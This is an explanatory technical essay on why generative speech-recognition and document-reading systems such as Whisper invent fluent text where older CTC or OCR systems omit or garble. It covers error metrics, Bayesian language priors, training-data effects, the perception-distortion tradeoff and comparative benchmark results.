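# Why generative transcription systems invent text where older systems left gaps

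## Recording tasks, the systems that do them, and the errors they make

Speech recognition turns speech into text, and optical character recognition (OCR) turns images of pages into text. Both are faithful-recording tasks, meaning the correct output contains what is in the source and nothing else. An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from the audio of a medical consultation. This task is looser because the scribe has to select and condense, but the note must still be based on what the doctor and patient said. Many current systems for these tasks contain a generative decoder, which writes text one piece at a time, much as a chatbot does. Researchers have found such systems producing fluent sentences that have no counterpart in the source.

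*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April 2023 Whisper returned "Take the bread and add butter", which is close, and then "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", which nobody had said. When the researchers submitted the same recording again in May, the first sentence was the same, but the second was an instruction to dip two or three sticks in egg wash. The table compares the invented sentence from April with other ways of getting the same six words wrong.

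| Output | Where it comes from | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", added after the spoken words | Whisper, April 2023 | Fabrication |
| "pick the bread and butter" | Made up for illustration | Omission without a visible gap |
| "pick the bread and [unclear]" | Made up for illustration | Omission with a visible gap |
| "pick the bredd an peenu butter" | Made up for illustration | Garble |

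### Omission, garble, fabrication and rewriting

An omission is source content missing from the record, whether or not the gap shows. A garble is wrong output that is visibly broken, such as non-words or scrambled phrases. A fabrication is fluent output with no support in the source. Rewriting replaces legible but unlikely source text with something more plausible. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes document-reading systems that receive the typo "prbolem" and return "problem". The paper distinguishes this from tests in which blur or an obstruction hides the letters and the system fills the gap.

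Most papers call fabrication "hallucination", but they define the term differently. In *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, Frieske and Shi (2024) define it as text that is fluent and coherent but semantically unrelated to the speech. In their example, a sentence about a "captain lake" and a "london dandy" was transcribed as several lines of dialogue with someone called Annabel. They contrast this with a phonetic error, "millimeter" transcribed as "miller made her", where the sound explains the mistake. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) told human annotators to mark any fragment with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. That test also catches a single stray "okay", which a reader might never notice. Koenecke and colleagues used a definition broad enough to include nonsensical text too. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore not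 directly comparable.

Loops, in which a recogniser prints the same words over and over, do not fit neatly into any of these definitions, because the speaker may well have said the words once. Barański and colleagues labelled loops differently depending on whether the repeated phrase was in the speech.

An omission alerts readers to go back to the source only if the gap is visible. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, checked 217 notes that doctors at two American health organisations had dictated in 2016. Deletions made up 34.7% of the errors in the software's raw output. In one note the doctor listed four allergies (furosemide, gabapentin, oxcarbazepine and yellow dye) and the software printed only "Yellow dye", which reads as a complete list. In another, the software dropped the abbreviation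 for "as needed" from an order for oxycodone, and neither the professional transcriptionist who edited the note nor the doctor who signed it restored the abbreviation. The study does include a visible gap, "no foreign ??__?? was identified", but it appears in the version a human transcriptionist had edited.

Long omissions can be just as hard to notice. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports a case in which a recogniser skipped eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words.

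### Counting the errors

To score a recogniser, researchers compare its output with a reference transcript, a human-made text that they treat as correct. A program aligns the two word by word using the fewest possible edits, a procedure that Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, apply to live dictation. Three kinds of difference result. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. Word error rate (WER) adds them up and divides by the length of the reference:

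WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference. Character error rate applies the same formula to characters.

In the bread example, N is 6. Whisper's April output has two substitutions ("take" for "pick" and "add" for "peanut"), no deletions, and nine insertions, which are the entire recipe sentence. WER is (2 + 0 + 9) / 6, or about 183%. It can exceed 100% because the number of extra words has no upper limit. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) reports loops from Whisper that pushed WER above 2,000% on single recordings.

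These three counts match the four kinds of error only loosely. An omission normally appears as deletions, and the made-up "pick the bread and butter" has one deletion in six words, a WER of 17%. The made-up garble has three substitutions, a WER of 50%. A fabrication can appear as insertions or substitutions. If a recogniser printed "thank you for watching my channel" after the six words about bread, the alignment would show six insertions. If it printed the same phrase instead of those words, the alignment would pair each invented word with a real one and show six substitutions, with no insertions or deletions, even though the speaker's whole sentence was missing. WER is 100% in both cases. Rewriting looks like any other substitution.

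Not every insertion is a serious fabrication. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, 59% of the errors were substitutions, 37% were deletions and about 4% were insertions. Of the insertions, 79% were function words such as pronouns and prepositions, many of which only tidied the speaker's grammar. Only one error resembled a hallucination, a fifteen-word utterance that the recogniser printed twice. But a single inserted function word can change the meaning of a report. Zhou and colleagues found "no" inserted before "distal biliary obstruction", which reversed the finding.

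The counts also depend on what the reference includes. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, point out that speech with stutters and false starts has two legitimate transcripts, a verbatim one and one of what the speaker meant to say. Someone dictating an article wants the repetitions removed, but a speech therapist needs them and would count their removal as an omission. Intended and spoken words also differ in speech without stuttering. When Mansoor and colleagues compared 106 scripted messages with what their reader said aloud, 4.2% of the words differed. WER has other faults that matter a good deal for fabrication and need fuller discussion.

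### How each kind of system produces text

*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) calls the older speech pipeline the classical architecture. It consists of separately built parts. An acoustic model estimates how probable the recorded sound would be if the speaker had said a given text. A pronunciation dictionary connects sounds to words. A language model estimates how probable the text is regardless of the sound, traditionally from counts of short word sequences. The system then searches for the text H that makes P(S|H) × P(H) largest, where S is the speech signal (Language Log, *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*). The second factor, P(H), is a language prior, the probability a system gives to a text before the source has any influence. The system needs it because phrases such as "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound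 nearly alike, as Microsoft's *Language Modeling for Speech Recognition* notes, and only the prior favours the likelier one.

A pipeline of this type can output only words in its dictionary. According to *Techniques for Vocabulary Expansion in Hybrid Speech Recognition Systems* (2020), it usually replaces an unknown word with a string of shorter, similar-sounding ones. In one dictation error that Zhou and colleagues collected, "lamotrigine therapy" became "layman will try therapy".

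Older systems could also make fluent errors. The same dictation software turned an instruction to follow up in three to five days into "neck veins are evaluated", which would pass unnoticed in a clinical note. In 2013 the linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *What use electrolytic pickling?*, discussed automatic YouTube captions that had rendered "what is a liberal education" as "what use electrolytic pickling". He blamed acoustic models that accepted such odd pronunciations that the language model could introduce words no listener could have heard. So a language prior was overriding the sound well before Whisper. But the prior was more constrained in the classical pipeline, which matches its words to successive slices of the recording, so each word has to account for some stretch of sound. Such a system can still put a wrong phrase over real speech, but it is much less likely to produce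 a recipe sentence where there is no speech.

Newer recognisers replace the separate parts with a single neural network. They all begin with an encoder, which converts the audio into a sequence of numerical summaries, one for each short slice. They differ in how they turn these summaries into text.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) labels each slice of audio with one character, word piece or "blank". The system then merges identical neighbouring labels and deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, slices labelled s – – e e – e e – – become "see", because the blank between the two runs of "e" keeps them apart. Given the encoder's output, the label for one slice does not depend on the labels chosen for the others, and the text can never have more characters or word pieces than the audio has slices. The procedure does not check that the letters form a word. CTC systems can still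 have a language prior, because the encoder may take in the whole utterance and, as de Oliveira and colleagues note, developers often add an external language model.

A transducer also moves through the slices in order, but at each one it may emit several labels or none before a blank moves it to the next slice. A second network summarises the labels emitted so far, and each new label depends on both that summary and the current slice.

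In an attention encoder-decoder, the design Whisper uses, the decoder is autoregressive, which means it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the audio and the tokens already written. Before each token, it gives every slice a weight, with the weights summing to one, and uses the weighted average of the slices to represent the audio. It stops when it produces a special end-of-sentence token. Unlike systems that step through the audio in a fixed order, it has no rule that makes the weights move forward or ties the number of tokens to the length of the recording. Some newer recognisers use a large language model, already trained on large amounts of text, as the decoder.

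Toyin and colleagues report two transcripts of a person who stutters saying "i had the th the th th therapy". A CTC model produced "i had the ta the ta they they a rapi". Canary, an attention encoder-decoder from NVIDIA, produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." Both are wrong, but the CTC output stays close to the sounds and is obviously garbled, while Canary's consists of ordinary words.

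Accuracy gives developers a reason to use generative decoders. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 recognisers, with figures updated to 27 March 2026. Systems with autoregressive transformer or large-language-model decoders had the lowest average WER on short English recordings. The best transducer ranked tenth and the best CTC model 34th, though the CTC model's WER of 7.40% was almost identical to the 7.44% of Whisper Large v3.

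Document reading has gone through a similar change. Traditional OCR recognises the characters on a page or line in sequence, and Lee and colleagues say it has essentially no language prior. A vision-language model (VLM) has an image encoder, a connector that converts image features into input for a language model, and the language model itself, which writes the transcription autoregressively. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) point out that the recognition task itself limits a traditional system's alphabet and output length. On their scans of Greek and Arabic books, only the VLMs repeated text or wrote in the wrong script, and their wrong words were more often real words than those of traditional systems.

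### Three testable forms of the claim

The idea that newer systems invent text where older ones left gaps is too vague to test as it stands. It contains at least three predictions, and each needs its own evidence.

*On the same input, generative decoders fabricate more than other designs.* Attention encoder-decoders and VLMs are clearly generative in this sense; CTC models and traditional OCR are not. Transducers are harder to place, because they condition on their own earlier output but keep to the order of the audio. They also complicate the claim. On difficult clips from company earnings calls, annotators employed by Barański and colleagues marked hallucinations in 33.7% of the outputs of Parakeet, a transducer, against 23.8% for Whisper large v3. Comparisons must also account for filtering that changes the input before it reaches the decoder. When Mansoor and colleagues placed a filter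 in front of Whisper to discard audio it classed as silence, WER on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4% because the filter removed words before the decoder received them.

One prediction is that *generative decoders fabricate most where the evidence is weak*, as in silence, heavy noise or blurred print. In the noisiest recordings that de Oliveira and colleagues tested, Whisper models made the fewest deletions and the most insertions. This fits the prediction, although insertions are only a rough measure of fabrications. The rewriting of fully legible print fits it less well. Rewriting may depend on how improbable the source text is, and a fair test has to vary that separately from how hard the text is to see or hear.

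*Stronger models shift further from deleting content to altering it.* This prediction comes from document editing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage that two weaker models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, did to documents over repeated edits, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. These shares can change without any increase in false text. If one model makes 70 deletions and 30 alterations, and its successor makes 10 deletions and the same 30 alterations, alteration rises from 30% of the errors to 75%. Testing whether stronger models fabricate more, and not just omit less, requires the absolute counts.

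## Why a generative decoder fills gaps: the theoretical account

An autoregressive decoder gives a probability to every possible transcript of a recording. For a transcript with tokens y₁ to yₙ, where yₙ is the end-of-text token, that probability is a product:

p(text | audio) = p(y₁ | audio) × p(y₂ | y₁, audio) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, audio)

Without the audio, this is the formula for an ordinary language model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model" in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced the system.

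### When the audio carries no information

Bayes' rule rewrites the same probability:

p(text | audio) = p(audio | text) × p(text) / p(audio)

The classical pipeline multiplied p(audio | text) by the language prior p(text), but engineers built the two as separate components. A generative decoder learns p(text | audio) directly, so engineers can't remove its prior or reduce its weight. That prior is roughly how often a text occurs in the decoder's training transcripts.

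Suppose a recording is so noisy that it fits every text equally well. Then p(audio | text) equals p(audio) for every text, the two cancel in Bayes' rule, and p(text | audio) = p(text), so the decoder's probabilities are just the prior. As the sound gets worse, candidate texts gradually differ less in how well they fit it, and differences in the prior count for more.

This does not yet prove that the decoder will invent text, because the empty transcript is also a possible output with its own prior probability. If most training clips had no text, a decoder that fell back on the prior would print nothing, but nearly all training clips have text. The following numbers are made up to show the effect.

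| Candidate transcript | Prior | Relative fit to the noise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for watching" | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Empty | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.015 |

Silence fits the noise one and a half times as well as the phrase does, but the phrase is still more probable, by 4 to 3. Silence would have to fit more than twice as well to be more probable than the phrase.

If every other text fits the noise as well as "Thanks for watching" does, the winning phrase has a probability of only about 2%. It wins because the remaining 98% is spread over a vast number of other texts, and the printed transcript doesn't show this uncertainty. If the program instead draws a transcript at random in proportion to the probabilities, it prints some text, rather than leaving a gap, more than 98% of the time.

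Writing one token at a time can further disadvantage an empty transcript. A program that always takes the most probable next token compares the end-of-text token with "Thanks", whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of every transcript that begins with that word. If those transcripts add up to 0.03 of the prior, the empty transcript has to fit the noise more than three times better to be chosen.

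Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to predict a special no-speech token for clips without speech, but they included these clips at a reduced rate, which lowers the prior probability of an empty transcript. They found that the token's probability alone was not enough to recognise a silent segment, so they combined it with a check on the probability the decoder assigned to its own text.

### Why CTC leaves gaps and fragments

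A CTC system labels slices of audio instead of choosing between whole phrases. An encoder that produces 50 slices per second, the rate Dekel, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use in *NLE*, divides two seconds of the same noise into 100 slices. In the simplest form of decoding, the system takes the most probable label for each slice.

Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 15 characters a second, so there are far more slices than characters, and the system has many chances to use the blank during training. Suppose that in each of 100 unclear slices, the blank gets a probability of 0.6 and the best letter gets 0.05. The blank wins every slice, and the transcript is empty. If a click in the recording lifts "t" above the blank in one slice, the system outputs a stray "t", but this doesn't make "h" more likely in the next slice. To print "Thanks for watching", the system would need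 each of the phrase's 19 characters, including spaces, to win its own slice in the right order.

CTC can also produce garble because it predicts each slice independently. Suppose a doctor prescribes "two" or "six" tablets, but a cough covers the number and the encoder rates both words equally likely. With one slice per letter, CTC splits its probability evenly between "t" and "s" in the first slice, "w" and "i" in the second, and "o" and "x" in the third. This makes eight strings equally likely: "two", "six", "twx", "tio", "tix", "swo", "swx" and "sio". Three quarters of the probability goes to strings that a reader would spot as errors. An autoregressive decoder also starts with "t" or "s" at even odds, but after "t" it gives nearly all the probability to "w" and then "o". It prints "two" or "six" and is wrong half the time, with no visible sign of the error.

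These mixed-up strings follow from the definition of CTC, whereas its tendency to output blanks is something that training normally produces and different training data could weaken. The encoder can also settle on one reading before labelling, and CTC then outputs a clean word too. Dekel and colleagues describe typical CTC errors as similar-sounding substitutions and missing words, especially in noise, and write that autoregressive systems can produce plausible but wrong content when the acoustic evidence is weak. This matches the theory, but they offer it as background to their own system and did not test it.

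### Where the transducer falls

A transducer uses its earlier labels to choose the next one, so it can avoid "twx" as an autoregressive decoder does, and can therefore produce fluent errors. But the blank competes with every new label, and the output ends after the last slice.

Unlike an end-of-text token, a blank only means that the next word has not started yet. A decoder that has written "Thanks for" is unlikely to stop there, because training transcripts seldom end mid-phrase. A transducer can emit a blank after the same two words, which is normal because speakers often pause mid-phrase. If the rest of the clip is noise, the transducer may keep emitting blanks until the end and leave the phrase unfinished.

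Toyin and colleagues' comparison of three NVIDIA models on stuttered speech only partly supports this middle position. When scored against what the speaker meant to say, the transducer had a WER of 23.8%, between 13.9% for Canary, the attention encoder-decoder, and 27.4% for the CTC model. But the transducer did worst when the reference included every sound the speaker made, with a WER of 28.3%, compared with 22.0% for Canary and 17.2% for the CTC model.

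### How one wrong token leads to more

In training, a decoder normally receives the correct preceding tokens when it predicts the next one, but in use it receives its own output, including any mistakes. Once it has written "Thanks" for a stretch of noise, "for watching" becomes likely whatever the recording contains.

The same feedback produces loops. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a speaker with an Indian accent read a sentence about an officer named Boyd, and Whisper large-v3 returned "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". After three copies of a phrase, a fourth fits the pattern better than almost any other continuation, and each further copy strengthens the pattern. Suppose the probability of another copy reaches 0.9 and stays there. A program that always takes the most probable continuation will never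 leave the loop, while one that picks continuations at random according to their probabilities will leave after nine more copies on average.

Radford and colleagues found that loops were more frequent when Whisper always took the most probable token. To reduce them, they used beam search, which keeps five candidate transcripts at once, and decoded again with more randomness if the text looked suspicious. One test flags text that a file-compression program can shrink by a factor of more than 2.4. Another checks the average probability of the tokens, but a loop can pass it easily because each copy makes the next more predictable. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, however, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) got more fabrications with wider beam searches when they added noise to speech.

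Free attention lets such text run on. Because the weights always sum to one, the decoder receives some average of the audio for every new token, even if all the slices contain only hiss. It doesn't track which slices it has already used, and can return to the same one any number of times. It stops only when it outputs the end-of-text token or reaches a limit set outside the model. In the sample code that accompanies OpenAI's *Whisper* large-v3, this limit is 448 tokens. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says about 75 words in that time, so a runaway transcript can be several times too long before it reaches the limit.

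A system can have a strong language prior without unlimited output length. Dekel and colleagues built a system that makes a CTC draft, then has a large language model edit all positions at once. If the draft has N tokens, the editor can add at most N + 1.

Free attention can also cause omissions. The decoder may produce the end-of-text token too early, or start transcribing after the first words. Radford and colleagues list missing words at the beginning or end of a segment among Whisper's remaining errors, along with loops and "complete hallucination." Free attention therefore explains why the text can differ from the recording, but whether the decoder adds or omits text depends on something else, such as the prior.

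In a long recording, mistakes can also pass from one window to the next. Whisper's program can give the decoder the previous window's text as context, and it uses timestamps predicted by the model to decide where the next window begins. In tests on seven sets of long recordings, adding the previous text lowered the average WER from 10.2% to 10.0%, but on excerpts from *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*, it raised WER from 4.6% to 6.2%.

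### What the training transcripts contain

The prior comes from the training data, and Whisper's data were noisy. Radford and colleagues collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024) describes the sources as mainly YouTube videos, though the Whisper paper does not name them. The developers cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each with the part of the transcript that fell within it.

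They also tried to remove bad transcripts by discarding pairs in which the spoken and written languages did not match, and by looking for signs of machine-made captions, such as text all in capitals or without commas. After training a first model, they inspected the sources on which it made the most errors and found many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or were out of step with it, along with machine captions that the filters had missed. Even after this, most of the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh speech with English translations were actually English speech with English captions.

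A caption that does not match its audio can encourage fabrication in two ways. It raises the prior probability of its text, as in the table above, and it can teach the model a false pairing between text and sound. If many training videos end with music while the caption reads "Thanks for watching", that text is a likely transcript of closing music in the training set, and a model that prints it has learned its data correctly. Here the audio is informative, but it makes the wrong text more likely. Bayes' rule covers both mechanisms, but they would produce different behaviour. A pure fallback on the prior would give much the same few texts for all kinds of useless audio, whereas false pairings would tie particular texts to particular sounds.

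"Thanks for watching" and subtitle credits are among Whisper's most common outputs for audio without speech. Barański and colleagues attribute them to its training on video transcripts. The wording makes this very plausible, but it is an inference from the output, since OpenAI released the models but not the training data.

Invented speaker names are a better-documented case. During development, Whisper tended to add plausible names that were almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues explain that many training transcripts name the speaker, while 30 seconds of audio seldom reveal who it is. When the transcript format required a name that the audio did not supply, the decoder fell back on its prior and filled in a likely one. The developers then briefly trained the models further on transcripts without speaker names, and the behaviour disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance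 between outputs and captions, because it shows the effect of changing the training data.

Later versions of Whisper learned largely from the output of an earlier one. According to OpenAI, large-v3 was trained on one million hours of audio with transcripts from the web and four million hours transcribed by large-v2. OpenAI had previously filtered machine transcripts out of the training data described in its 2022 paper, because research on translation had shown that training on them could harm a model's performance. Large-v2 was known to fabricate text, and large-v3 was trained to treat any sentence large-v2 had invented as correct. It is unknown whether large-v3 inherited fabrications in this way. OpenAI reports that it makes 10–20% fewer errors than large-v2, but an overall error rate can fall while fabrications increase.

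Accepting imperfect transcripts allowed Whisper to train on more, and more varied, data. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) credits the size and variety of that data for Whisper's resistance to noise and unfamiliar accents. When Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a CTC model that had the same word error rate on clear read speech, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average across other datasets.

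### The price of realism in image restoration

Researchers who restore blurred or noisy images face a similar problem and have worked out more of the mathematics. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) use two measures to judge an algorithm that estimates an original image from a degraded version. Distortion is the average difference between the estimate and the original. Perceptual quality is how closely the algorithm's outputs, taken together, resemble real images, whether or not each output matches its original. It is perfect when an ideal observer cannot tell outputs from real images better than chance.

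A single pixel shows why these goals conflict. Suppose it was either black (−1) or white (+1) with equal probability, and the damage has erased it completely. Answering grey (0) gives a squared error of 1 every time, and no other answer has a lower average. But the original images contain no grey pixels, so a grey pixel reveals that the image was restored. Choosing black or white at random looks perfectly real, but the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, which averages 2.

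Blau and Michaeli prove that, for every measure of distortion, whenever the original cannot be recovered exactly, reducing distortion past a certain point makes the output less realistic. For squared error, they also prove that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum distortion. An algorithm can reach that bound by drawing its answer at random from all the originals that could have produced the degraded image, in proportion to their probability.

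A formula from the theory in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021), which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates, gives the exact cost for squared error:

D(P) = D\* + (max{P\* − P, 0})²

D\* is the lowest possible distortion, P\* is how far the outputs of the most accurate algorithm are from looking real, and P is how far from looking real the user will allow outputs to be. In the pixel example, D\* and P\* both equal 1. Going halfway to realism (P = 0.5) raises the distortion from 1 to 1.25, and going the rest of the way (P = 0) raises it to 2, so distortion rises faster as the outputs get closer to looking real.

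Later work applies this to hallucination. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) measure the spread of a restoration's errors and prove that perfect realism at least doubles the smallest possible spread. Roughly, a realistic algorithm picks one plausible original while the true one is another, so the uncertainty counts twice. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) consider all the realistic originals compatible with a measurement. The more these originals differ, the larger the false details a realistic algorithm can add without contradicting the measurement. Their bounds depend on how the measurement was made, not on the algorithm, so a better model cannot remove the problem entirely. They also cite an MRI study in which 94.5% of AI-accelerated scans had good or fair image quality, yet 84.8% contained new artefacts.

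### From blurred images to gaps in transcripts

*Introducing the Perception-Distortion Tradeoff into the Rate-Distortion Theory of General Information Sources* (2018) defines the trade-off for data of any kind, not only images, in the setting of compression. For a transcript, distortion could be the number of wrong words, and perceptual quality could be how closely the text resembles real transcripts. A grey smear in an image then corresponds to a garble or a mark such as "[unclear]", and a sharp but wrong detail corresponds to a fabrication.

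An experiment by Blau and Michaeli resembles the choice between omission and fabrication. They added 5,400 blank images to 54,000 images of handwritten digits, covered samples with noise, and had an algorithm return the single most probable original. As the noise increased, the algorithm returned more blanks. Every digit image was different, so each had a prior of about 1 in 59,400, while the blank had a prior of 1 in 11. The algorithm picks the most common single answer, which was the blank in this collection. The roles are reversed in the "Thanks for watching" example, where the most common answer in a collection of captioned videos may be a stock phrase. If the algorithm had drawn at random from the possible originals, it would have produced a digit about ten times out of eleven under heavy noise.

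The two kinds of error also differ in how easy they are to catch. *HalluGen* (2025) separates false details that contradict the degraded image, which a comparison with that image will reveal, from those compatible with it, which take the original image or expert knowledge to detect. Similarly, a listener can catch a recipe transcribed from silence because it contradicts the recording, but can't tell from the recording alone that "six" is wrong when a cough hid the word "two".

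The parallel fails in several places. The trade-off exists only where the original cannot be recovered. The correct transcript of a truly silent recording is certain to be empty, so a recogniser that prints text there loses accuracy without gaining realism, and the trade-off does not justify the error.

Text also has no natural equivalent of the grey an algorithm can produce by averaging two images, since the average of "two" and "six" is not a word. A transcript can express doubt only through a convention such as "[unclear]". If the training transcripts use that convention often enough, a marked gap looks as real as any sentence, and the requirement that output look realistic no longer favours invention. The factor of two applies to squared error, and the proof does not extend it to counts of wrong words.

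Recognisers such as Whisper learn only to predict the next token, with no separate goal of producing realistic text. In image restoration, developers often add such a goal explicitly, and when Blau and Michaeli gave it more weight in training, their algorithm's outputs went from blurred and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. But a decoder that learned the true probabilities and drew its text from them would be the algorithm that achieves perfect realism, so fluent output does not require a separate goal. Word error rate also gives developers an incentive to fill gaps, because it counts a missing word as one error, the same as a wrong word. In practice, Whisper first looks for the most probable text and draws at random only when the result fails its checks, which brings it closer to the algorithm that returned blanks.

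### How closely real models follow the theory

The derivation from Bayes' rule describes a decoder that has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. A real network only approximates them, and the rule does not constrain its output at all for sounds unlike anything in training. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for Whisper's fabrications, that the models mix predicting the next word with transcribing the audio, but presents it as a hypothesis.

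Some evidence suggests that decoders don't invent text only because they lack information about the audio. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal states of Whisper's decoder clearly separated speech from other sounds, yet Whisper produced confident transcripts for both. The decoder therefore wrote text even when its states contained the information that nobody was speaking. A pure fallback on the prior for lack of evidence would not explain this. Whisper may have learned false pairings of sound and text from captions, or it may fail to use the information in its own states.

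*Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) suggests that larger speech models fabricate more because their language priors are stronger. In the same paper, however, a recogniser that used CTC to filter out redundant slices and extra layers to connect the text to the audio was more accurate with a larger language model than with smaller ones. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) attributes the problem to how work is divided between the encoder and the language model. In its account, the encoder should identify the sounds and leave only questions of meaning to the language model. If the encoder passes on too little information, the language model also identifies the sounds, using its knowledge of text.

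Bayes' rule is compatible with either view because the outcome depends on the strength of the prior relative to the evidence. A system with a stronger prior may still fabricate less if its encoder is also better. Ginjala and colleagues found something similar when they blanked out parts of recordings. Recognisers built on large language models inserted 38 times fewer words than Whisper, although their decoders had learned from far more text. Loops returned in models whose encoders heavily compressed the audio. Insertions are only a rough measure of fabrication, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the strength of the prior alone determines how much a system fabricates.

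Radford and colleagues suspected that Whisper's robustness came partly from its strong decoder, but they could not separate the decoder's contribution from the encoder's. To do so, they suggested training a version with CTC in place of the decoder. The same experiment would show how much of the fabrication comes from the decoder, because both versions would be trained on the same data.

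## Comparisons of speech recognisers on the same audio

Dekel and colleagues at IBM Research built three recognisers on a single encoder of their own and counted the substitutions, deletions and insertions each made on the same recordings. Radford and colleagues had suggested a similar comparison.

### One encoder, three ways of writing the text

The first recogniser is the encoder with its CTC output. The second adds a language model of about a billion parameters, IBM's Granite 4.0, which writes the transcript one token at a time. The third is NLE, in which the same language model edits the CTC draft. The second and third were trained on the same 70,000 hours of speech in five languages, and the encoder did not change during that training.

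Averaged over 19 test sets, the autoregressive model had the highest insertion rate. The editor had the lowest insertion rate and the highest deletion rate. This difference barely shows in total word error rate (WER), which was 6.48% for the autoregressive model and 6.54% for the editor, compared with 7.40% for CTC.

The contrast was sharper on poor audio. The AMI collection contains the same meetings recorded through headsets and through one distant microphone.

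| Recogniser | WER, headset | WER, distant microphone |
|---|---|---|
| CTC | 9.4% | 24.4% |
| Autoregressive | 8.6% | 23.8% |
| Editor | 8.3% | 21.4% |

On the distant recordings, the autoregressive model inserted far more words than the other two. Dekel and colleagues suggest that it may have been hallucinating where the acoustic evidence was weak, as the theory predicts, but they did not check the insertions against the audio. Distant microphones also pick up other people in the room, so some of the insertions may be words that a second speaker really said.

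The editor is harder to fit into a simple contrast between generative and older systems. It has the same language model as the autoregressive recogniser but inserted the fewest words, so a strong language prior does not by itself produce insertions. Unlike the autoregressive recogniser, the editor starts from a draft, can add only a limited number of tokens, and was trained with the CTC method. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

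The editor can still make fluent errors. When a speaker said "both are extremely important", the CTC draft was "i ar h extremely important", and the editor changed it to "these are extremely important". Unlike the draft, the edited version shows no visible sign of a mistake, and its error counts as a substitution.

In another example, the reference transcript distorted the counts by leaving out the title, chapter and narrator given at the start of a French audiobook recording. The CTC draft included a garbled version of this introduction, so the scoring counted insertions for speech that was in the recording. The editor removed the introduction, following a convention in its training transcripts, and received no penalty.

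An autoregressive recogniser's insertion rate also depends on how its decoder uses the audio. In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, a small language model that received audio and text in one combined sequence had an insertion rate of 3.69% on clear audiobook recordings. Adding layers that attend only to the audio, and a CTC component that helps to locate words in time, reduced the rate to 0.74%, although the model was still autoregressive. Deletions barely changed (0.63% before and 0.64% after), and substitutions rose slightly. With the CTC component alone, the insertion rate was still 3.50%, so the attention layers seem to account for most of the reduction.

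### How the balance changes with training data

In *Supplementary Resources and Analysis for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025), Rossenbach, Schmitt and colleagues trained several designs of speech recogniser from scratch on Loquacious, a collection of English speech that ranges from audiobooks to YouTube videos. They used two subsets, of 250 and 2,500 hours. The models had encoders of similar size and design, and each model had between 75 and 101 million parameters in total.

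On audiobooks, the designs barely differed after the longer training, each deleting 0.5–0.7% of the words and inserting 0.7–0.8%. They differed much more on YouTube recordings. The CTC model in the table labels slices of audio with speech sounds, which a pronunciation dictionary and a separate language model then turn into words. All rates are percentages of the words in the reference transcript.

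| Design | Training | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention encoder-decoder | 250 hours | 9.9 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 18.3 |
| Attention encoder-decoder | 2,500 hours | 5.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 13.2 |
| Transducer | 250 hours | 9.6 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 18.5 |
| Transducer | 2,500 hours | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| CTC | 250 hours | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 15.6 |
| CTC | 2,500 hours | 5.8 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 14.0 |

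With 2,500 hours of training, the encoder-decoder and the transducer inserted more words than they deleted, while the CTC model deleted more than twice as many as it inserted. With 250 hours, every model deleted more than it inserted. The tendency to insert therefore varied with the amount of training as well as the design.

When the training data grew from 250 to 2,500 hours, the encoder-decoder's insertions rose from 3.9% to 4.8%, even though its total errors fell by more than a quarter. The prediction about stronger models requires this kind of absolute increase. More data may not be the only cause, because the model trained on 2,500 hours also had a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces, compared with 1,000 for the other.

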